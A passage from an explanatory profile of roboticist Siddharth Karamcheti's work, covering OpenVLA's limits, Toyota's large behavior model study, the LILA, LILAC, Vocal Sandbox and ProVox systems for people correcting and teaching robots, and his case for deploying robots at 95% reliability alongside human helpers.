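Speed was a bigger problem. OpenVLA produced about six actions a second on a high-end gaming graphics card, while some two-armed robots need 50. Compressing the model by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 slowed it to 1.2 actions a second on the team's hardware, and its success rate fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. A 4-bit version ran at three actions a second and succeeded 71.9% of the time. The 8-bit version predicted recorded actions about as accurately as the 4-bit one, so the researchers blamed its failures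 on the delay.

OpenVLA also used only one current image, without earlier images or information from the robot's joints. Its developers acknowledged that it usually succeeded less than 90% of the time, which is too unreliable for most practical work.

### What has replaced it

Later models have changed much of this recipe. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces the 256 bins with continuous numbers. It also addresses the speed problem by predicting several future movements at once instead of one token at a time.

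By June 2026, most new VLAs used VLMs of 2 to 4 billion parameters, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026). The largest VLM on that paper's list was Prismatic, at 7 billion. Many of the new VLAs produced movements through diffusion or a related method, flow matching. Companies have also moved beyond single arms. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google model that controls a robot's whole body, from its feet to its fingertips.

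OpenVLA has lasted longer as a base for research. It was the first fully open VLA of its size, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes, and researchers could inspect and change every stage of its robot training. Many later projects built on it, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). One of them, *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), used it to study whether learning by trial and error helps VLAs handle new situations.

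### Toyota's test of large behavior models

The four-trial difference on the Google robot is typical of robotics, where most studies run few trials because each one takes a person's time. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), a large team at the Toyota Research Institute, set out to measure robot performance more carefully. They studied large behavior models (LBMs), the institute's name for single robot policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks.

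Barreiros and colleagues show on the project's website that with 50 trials, the confidence interval around a success rate is usually 20 to 30 percentage points wide. A policy that succeeds half the time could easily appear to beat an equally good one by 10 points. The researchers concluded that many robotics papers may be reporting noise.

Karamcheti was one of 51 "second authors", who assisted with infrastructure, data collection or comments on the paper, while 23 first authors did most of the work. Toyota later spun out Walden Robotics, where Karamcheti led autonomy research. *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and no legs* (Popa, 2026) describes the company as a maker of factory robots.

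The Toyota team trained its LBMs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About 545 hours came from its own 532 tasks and the rest from Open X-Embodiment. Each model uses diffusion to plan 1.6 seconds of movement for two arms, carries out the first half, and then plans again. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network from scratch on one task at a time.

For each real-world test, an operator arranged the objects to match a reference picture laid over the live camera image. Each policy then made one attempt from that arrangement. The policies ran in random order, which spread changes in lighting evenly across them, and the operator did not know which one was running, which kept the operator's hopes from affecting the score. The operator recorded success and answered yes-or-no questions about each step, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. A separate group rechecked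 about 27% of the trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of those.

The team ran 1,800 real-world trials this way, 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition, and more than 47,000 in simulation. It compared policies trained on a single task, LBMs with only broad training (pretraining), and LBMs trained further on the task being tested (fine-tuning).

Pretraining helped most when fine-tuning followed. Across all tasks combined, fine-tuned LBMs beat single-task policies in both simulation and the real world. The benefit was clearest when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data, the fine-tuned LBM was significantly better than single-task policies on three under normal conditions, and on ten when the team changed things like the lighting, colors and camera positions.

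Fine-tuned LBMs also needed only a third to a fifth as many demonstrations as a policy trained from scratch to reach the same performance. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, an LBM fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations, about 34 of 229, completed more of the steps than a single-task policy trained on all of them. Adding more tasks to the pretraining data improved performance steadily, with no sudden jump.

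Without fine-tuning, the pretrained LBM was significantly worse than single-task policies in three of eight real-world comparisons and significantly better in none. The researchers partly blamed its small language component, which made it unreliable at following instructions. Even after fine-tuning, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 simulated trials of turning a cup upside down. The researchers also tested five long real-world tasks, including slicing an apple and installing a bicycle brake rotor. The fine-tuned LBM completed significantly more steps on four of them but fully succeeded significantly more often on only two.

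After the trials, the team found that a coding error had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real-world tests would have cost too much, so the team retrained the model and compared the two versions in simulation. They performed similarly under normal conditions, but the corrected model did better when conditions changed. The published results may therefore slightly understate the benefit of pretraining.

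A larger uncertainty is how much the results would change if a model were trained again. Mistral had addressed this by training each language model five times. The Toyota team measured how much a trained policy's results vary from trial to trial, but considered the effect of retraining too expensive to test properly.

A journal version by Barreiros and colleagues has since appeared in *Science Robotics*. In April 2026 the team published individual trial outcomes in *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation*, so others can check the statistics. The data shortage that Karamcheti's section described in 2021 remains. In a later Toyota study, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies*, Lin, Arora and colleagues wrote that LBMs still adapt poorly to new situations because the available robot data covers too few of them.

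## Robots that people correct and teach, and his case for keeping people nearby

While he was building large models, Karamcheti worked with Dorsa Sadigh on a different way to address the shortage of robot data. They developed systems in which a person stays beside the robot and supplies what it has not learned, at first with a joystick and later mostly by talking.

### A joystick that changes with the instruction

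The first system, LILA, grew out of work on robot arms that help people with physical disabilities eat and drink. The arm's hand can move in three directions and turn in three ways, but a joystick has only two axes. With ordinary controls, the user can steer only two of these six movements at a time and has to keep switching modes, which is slow and frustrating.

Sadigh's lab already had a partial solution, called learned latent actions. One network compresses each movement in the demonstrations into two numbers, and another learns to rebuild the full movement from those numbers and the robot's current state. After training, the joystick supplies the two numbers. But when the robot's hand is next to a milk jug, the user may want to lift the jug, pour from it or push it aside, and the joystick's two axes can't cover all of those movements.

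*LILA* (Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021) also gave both networks the user's instruction. After "grab the cereal bowl," one axis might move the hand toward the bowl while the other adjusts its angle for the grip. After an instruction to pour milk, one axis might tilt the jug while the other changes its height. To handle unfamiliar wording, LILA replaces each instruction with the most similar one from its training data, so "yellow in purple" became an instruction to put the yellow banana in the purple basket.

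Ten university students tried LILA on breakfast tasks while a staff member typed in their instructions. At every stage of the tasks, they did significantly better with LILA than with mode switching or with a policy that worked alone, even though that policy had learned from twice as many demonstrations. Success still dropped steeply at the final step, which often needed fine control. Many users also called out corrections such as "a little to the right" when the arm strayed, but LILA couldn't use them.

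### Correcting the robot partway through

Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, extended LILA to accept such corrections and called the result LILAC. Yuchen Cui and Karamcheti were equal first authors. The robot's movement $a$, a list of six numbers, depends on the two joystick readings $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$a = z_1 b_1 + z_2 b_2$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the directions of movement that the two axes control. A small network computes them from the latest instruction or correction and, when relevant, the positions of the robot and nearby objects.

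Suppose a person says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf," and the network sets $b_1$ to $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0)$, a value made up for this example. The first three entries stand for forward, sideways and upward movement, and the last three for rotations. Pushing the joystick halfway along its first axis moves the hand 0.4 units forward and 0.3 up. The book arrives at the shelf slightly crooked, and neither axis can straighten it. The person says "tilt down a little bit," and $b_1$ becomes $(0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)$. The same half push now only turns the hand. Once the book is level, the person presses a button to cancel the correction, and the joystick again controls the motions for the original instruction.

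LILAC is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and a learned policy divide control of the robot. Its network only sets the available directions, and the person decides whether and how far to move along them. When the joystick is centered, both readings are zero and the robot stays still, whatever the person has said. Some other systems instead blend the person's command with one the policy chooses.

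The language model GPT-3 labels each phrase by whether its meaning depends on the surroundings. "Towards the blue marker" does, while "to the left" does not, so the network processes the second phrase without using the scene. One example of "to the left" can then work in any scene, so the network needs much less training data. The researchers used 50 demonstrations of whole tasks, plus corrections that took less than two hours to record. The network has 188,000 parameters and trains on a laptop.

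Twelve university students each did three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer by a small knob, with LILAC, LILA and an autonomous policy. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage, and its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant from grasping onward. Participants also significantly preferred it on six of seven survey measures. But the comparison with LILA doesn't isolate the value of corrections, because only LILAC used GPT-3 to judge when the scene mattered.

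LILAC considers only the latest phrase, so it can't interpret "no, the other way" or "undo that." Some participants relied on corrections for most of a task and moved one axis at a time, which is close to the mode switching that LILA had improved on. People also disagreed about whether "tilt" and "rotate" referred to their own point of view or the robot's, much like the confusion over "north" in the Brown experiments.

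*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) addresses the same problem of steering a robot mid-task, now with VLAs, and cites both LILA and LILAC.

### Vocal Sandbox: teaching during the job

A LILAC correction lasts only until the person cancels it, so the robot needs the same help next time. *Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that keeps what people teach it. Jennifer Grannen and Karamcheti were equal first authors.

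The system gives a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a list of the actions and objects available to the robot, written as code. The model turns each spoken request into a short program, so "Place the candy in the gift bag" becomes `pickup(CANDY); goto(GIFT_BAG); release()`. When a request includes something that isn't on the list, the robot alerts the person, who can then teach it.

| Missing item | What the person does | What the system adds |
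|---|---|---|
| An action, "pack" | Explains it using actions the robot knows | A new command that works with other objects |
| An object, "green toy car" | Clicks on it in the camera image | A name linked to that object |
| A motion, "track" | Moves the arm by hand once | A movement with adjustable start, end and speed |

To teach "pack," a person might say "Pick up the candy; go above the bag; drop it." The language model translates this into the three-step program above. The system then replaces the candy with a placeholder, using a technique from a 2020 paper by Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang. It adds the result to the list as `pack(obj)`. From then on, "pack the toy car" runs the same steps with the car. The gift bag stays fixed in the program, so packing things into a box would take another lesson.

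When a command names an unknown object, the language model uses the rest of the command to identify which words name it. In "grab the green toy car," it can match "grab" to `pickup`, which requires an object, so the remaining words must name that object. The person clicks on the car in the image, another model outlines it, and a depth camera gives its position in space. The system tracks the outline so that the phrase keeps referring to the same car.

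Motions are harder to describe in words, so the person guides the arm along the path. The system fits a smooth curve to that one demonstration and can stretch the curve between new start and end points. A camera movement taught around a Lego figure can then be reused around a tower.

Before the robot moves, a screen shows the program and the object or path it will use, and the person has to approve them. The screen also helps people trace mistakes. If the robot is about to pack a ball instead of candy, the program may name the wrong object, or the vision model may have marked the wrong spot. Karamcheti called this modularity "the key mechanism we have right now for trust and reliability" in Stanford HAI's *Making Robots Real Partners in Daily Life* (2024).

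Eight non-experts tested the system over 23 hours of robot time. Each person assembled four gift bags with each of three versions. One version could not learn, another could learn actions from explanations but not from clicks, and the full version could learn from both. The robot could pack candy, Play-Doh and a toy car while the person copied out a 96-word card by hand, so supervising the robot took time away from the card.

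Participants taught 17 new actions in all and an average of 16 lower-level skills. Grannen and colleagues reported that the full version needed 22.1% less supervision time than the simpler ones. It also carried out 19.7% more steps per spoken command and had 67.1% fewer failures when executing individual skills. The drop in failures was statistically significant against both simpler versions, but the increase in steps was significant only against the version that could not learn. The paper's introduction describes the 22.1% as faster task performance, but the experiment measured supervision time.

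Participants rated the full version higher than the version that could not learn for ease and helpfulness, but not significantly higher for predictability or trust. The researchers attribute this to robots becoming somewhat less predictable whenever they act on their own.

In a second test, one of the researchers spent two hours making a Lego stop-motion film with the robot as camera operator. The 52-second film had 232 frames. The robot shot 43% of them by itself, using camera movements the researcher had taught it. The same lesson allowed it to shoot 30 frames when told to "pan around slowly" and eight when told to "pan around quickly." The test shows how far an expert can build on earlier lessons, though a newcomer might not get as far.

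Skills learned from so little data are too crude for delicate work such as helping someone bathe. The relationship is also one-sided, because the person always leads and the robot waits for the next request.

In *ProVox*, Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues (2025) had the robot pause after each step, propose the next one and wait for approval. Before starting, users describe their goal and can define actions in their own terms. In a test with 26 people, the system suggested an average of nine useful actions when it had both the goal and the user-defined actions, four with the goal alone, three with the actions alone and fewer than one with neither.

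Nine people then packed three lunch bags in an average of 11.63 minutes with ProVox, compared with 18.98 minutes with Vocal Sandbox. The ProVox time excludes 5.58 minutes of setup. Including setup, the time saving shrinks from 39% to about 9%, although it would grow on longer jobs because setup happens only once. Participants also spent 19% less time giving instructions with ProVox.

### His case for deploying robots at 95 percent

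In 2024 Karamcheti told Stanford HAI that making robots easier to teach would bring them into people's lives sooner. By August 2026, when Georgia Tech interviewed him, he had developed this into an argument for deploying robots that succeed 95% of the time, beside people who can help and teach them. Many companies and labs are investing to reach 99%, but he said that going from 95% to 99% takes much more data than going from 90% to 95%. The published interview does not discuss AI risk, alignment or regulation.

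Karamcheti gave no figures for the data, but his claim is plausible. Going from 90% to 95% halves the failures, while going from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of those that remain. If halving the failure rate always took four times as much data, a robot that needed 1,000 demonstrations to reach 90% would need 4,000 for 95% and 100,000 for 99%. If it took only twice as much, the totals would be 2,000 and 10,000, so going from 95% to 99% would still take 8,000 more demonstrations, compared with 1,000 more to go from 90% to 95%.

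How much the extra data helps depends on the length of the job. The table assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently and that a helper completes any failed step so the job can continue.

| Success rate per step | Failures in 200 one-step jobs | Ten-step jobs finished without help | Times a helper steps in over 200 ten-step jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 35% | 200 |
| 95% | 10 | 60% | 100 |
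| 99% | 2 | 90% | 20 |

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a robot working alone would fail to finish 40% of ten-step jobs, too many for it to be useful for most purposes. With a helper, it needs assistance about once every two jobs. If each job saves a worker ten minutes and each rescue takes three, 200 jobs save 2,000 minutes and the rescues take up 300. That leaves 85% of the time saved, compared with 97% at the higher success rate. On these invented figures, Karamcheti's argument holds up well, especially if the robot learns from each rescue.

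But the calculation assumes that the worker can do something else until the robot asks for help. If the worker has to watch for failures, most of the 2,000 minutes may be lost. How well the robot detects its own failures can therefore matter more than whether it succeeds 95% or 99% of the time.

Vocal Sandbox solves only part of this problem. The robot can report an unknown word, but a person has to notice when it marks the wrong object. Some failures are silent, as when Toyota's robot never left its starting position in the cup-turning test. *VADER* (Ahn, Arenas and colleagues, including Sadigh, 2024) addresses the problem directly by combining planning with failure detection and making asking for help one of the robot's skills.

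The helper also has to be close enough to respond, but doesn't necessarily need training. Serve Robotics, which has 2,000 delivery robots on sidewalks in 20 cities, has a prototype that asks passersby to press the crosswalk button, according to Axios' *Robots learn to ask humans for help* (2026). The example comes from a promotional video, and busy pedestrians may be less willing to help.

Finally, a person can only correct a failure that does no lasting harm. In the LILAC study, the autonomous policy knocked over a cup while trying to water a plant. The researchers had filled the cup with marbles instead of water, but a robot carrying hot soup would need help before the mistake. A 95% success rate doesn't distinguish between these accidents, since each counts as one failure. To guard against worse accidents, the ProVox team limited the arm's force and provided two software and two hardware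 emergency stops. LILA's users could stop the arm simply by letting go of the joystick.

### Walden Robotics and the demand for reliability

Walden Robotics, which split off from the Toyota Research Institute in January 2026, follows much the same strategy. Co-founder Adrien Gaidon (2026), in *Rapidly Deploying Useful General-Purpose Robots at Walden Robotics*, contrasts it with that of companies that "aim to build perfect autonomy before deploying." He describes autonomy as a ratio that rises as robots do real work and people give them feedback. Karamcheti led autonomy research at the company, so this isn't independent support for his view. Georgia Tech calls that his most recent industry role, which leaves it unclear whether he still holds it alongside his professorship.

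The company's robots have worked in a Toyota plant in North America since February, according to The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs*. They load and unload car parts, clean machinery and gather parts for assembly. They have wheels partly because wheeled robots can slow down and stop more easily around people, which helps them meet existing factory safety rules.

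Stevens (2026), in *Data centers to factory floors*, reports that the robots have worked full shifts alongside people since May and describes them as knowing when to ask for help. That describes the product, but testing Karamcheti's argument would require figures on missed failures and the time people spend helping. Walden's chief executive, Russ Tedrake, has said that "success is not assured" and that the business case and the costs per robot need careful thought, according to The Next Web.

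Factories also have the strongest case for higher reliability. In Boston Dynamics' *Trends in Robotics*, a speaker for the company singles out the "incredible degree of reliability that is necessary to deploy robots" on factory lines as a problem that still has no good solution. The speaker puts the standard on today's lines at 99.7%. At that rate, 200 ten-step jobs would need about six rescues, compared with 100 at 95%. The difference matters most where one stalled machine holds up all the others, because a three-minute rescue then delays the whole line as well as taking up one person's time.

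Boston Dynamics also makes Stretch, a robot that unloads boxes on its own. Stretch robots have unloaded more than 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). At that volume, a 95% success rate would leave 40,000 boxes a week for people to handle. But unloading boxes is one narrow job, and Karamcheti is mainly interested in robots that share varied work with people.

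A second AI system could also provide the help. *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026) describes how the company Avride sends hundreds of delivery robots through city streets on their own, with vision-language models in the cloud as a backup. If such systems can handle most unusual cases, a robot may need a person nearby much less often.

People in the field also disagree about how soon more data will make the helper unnecessary. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect the approach behind chatbots to produce humanoid robots that can replace factory workers within a few years, according to Design World (2025). The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg disagrees, citing a "100,000-year data gap."

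Karamcheti told Georgia Tech that he wants robots to do and learn more when he leaves the room, but he also objected to videos of robots folding laundry with nobody around. He would rather have a robot that lets him do more than one that replaces all his work.
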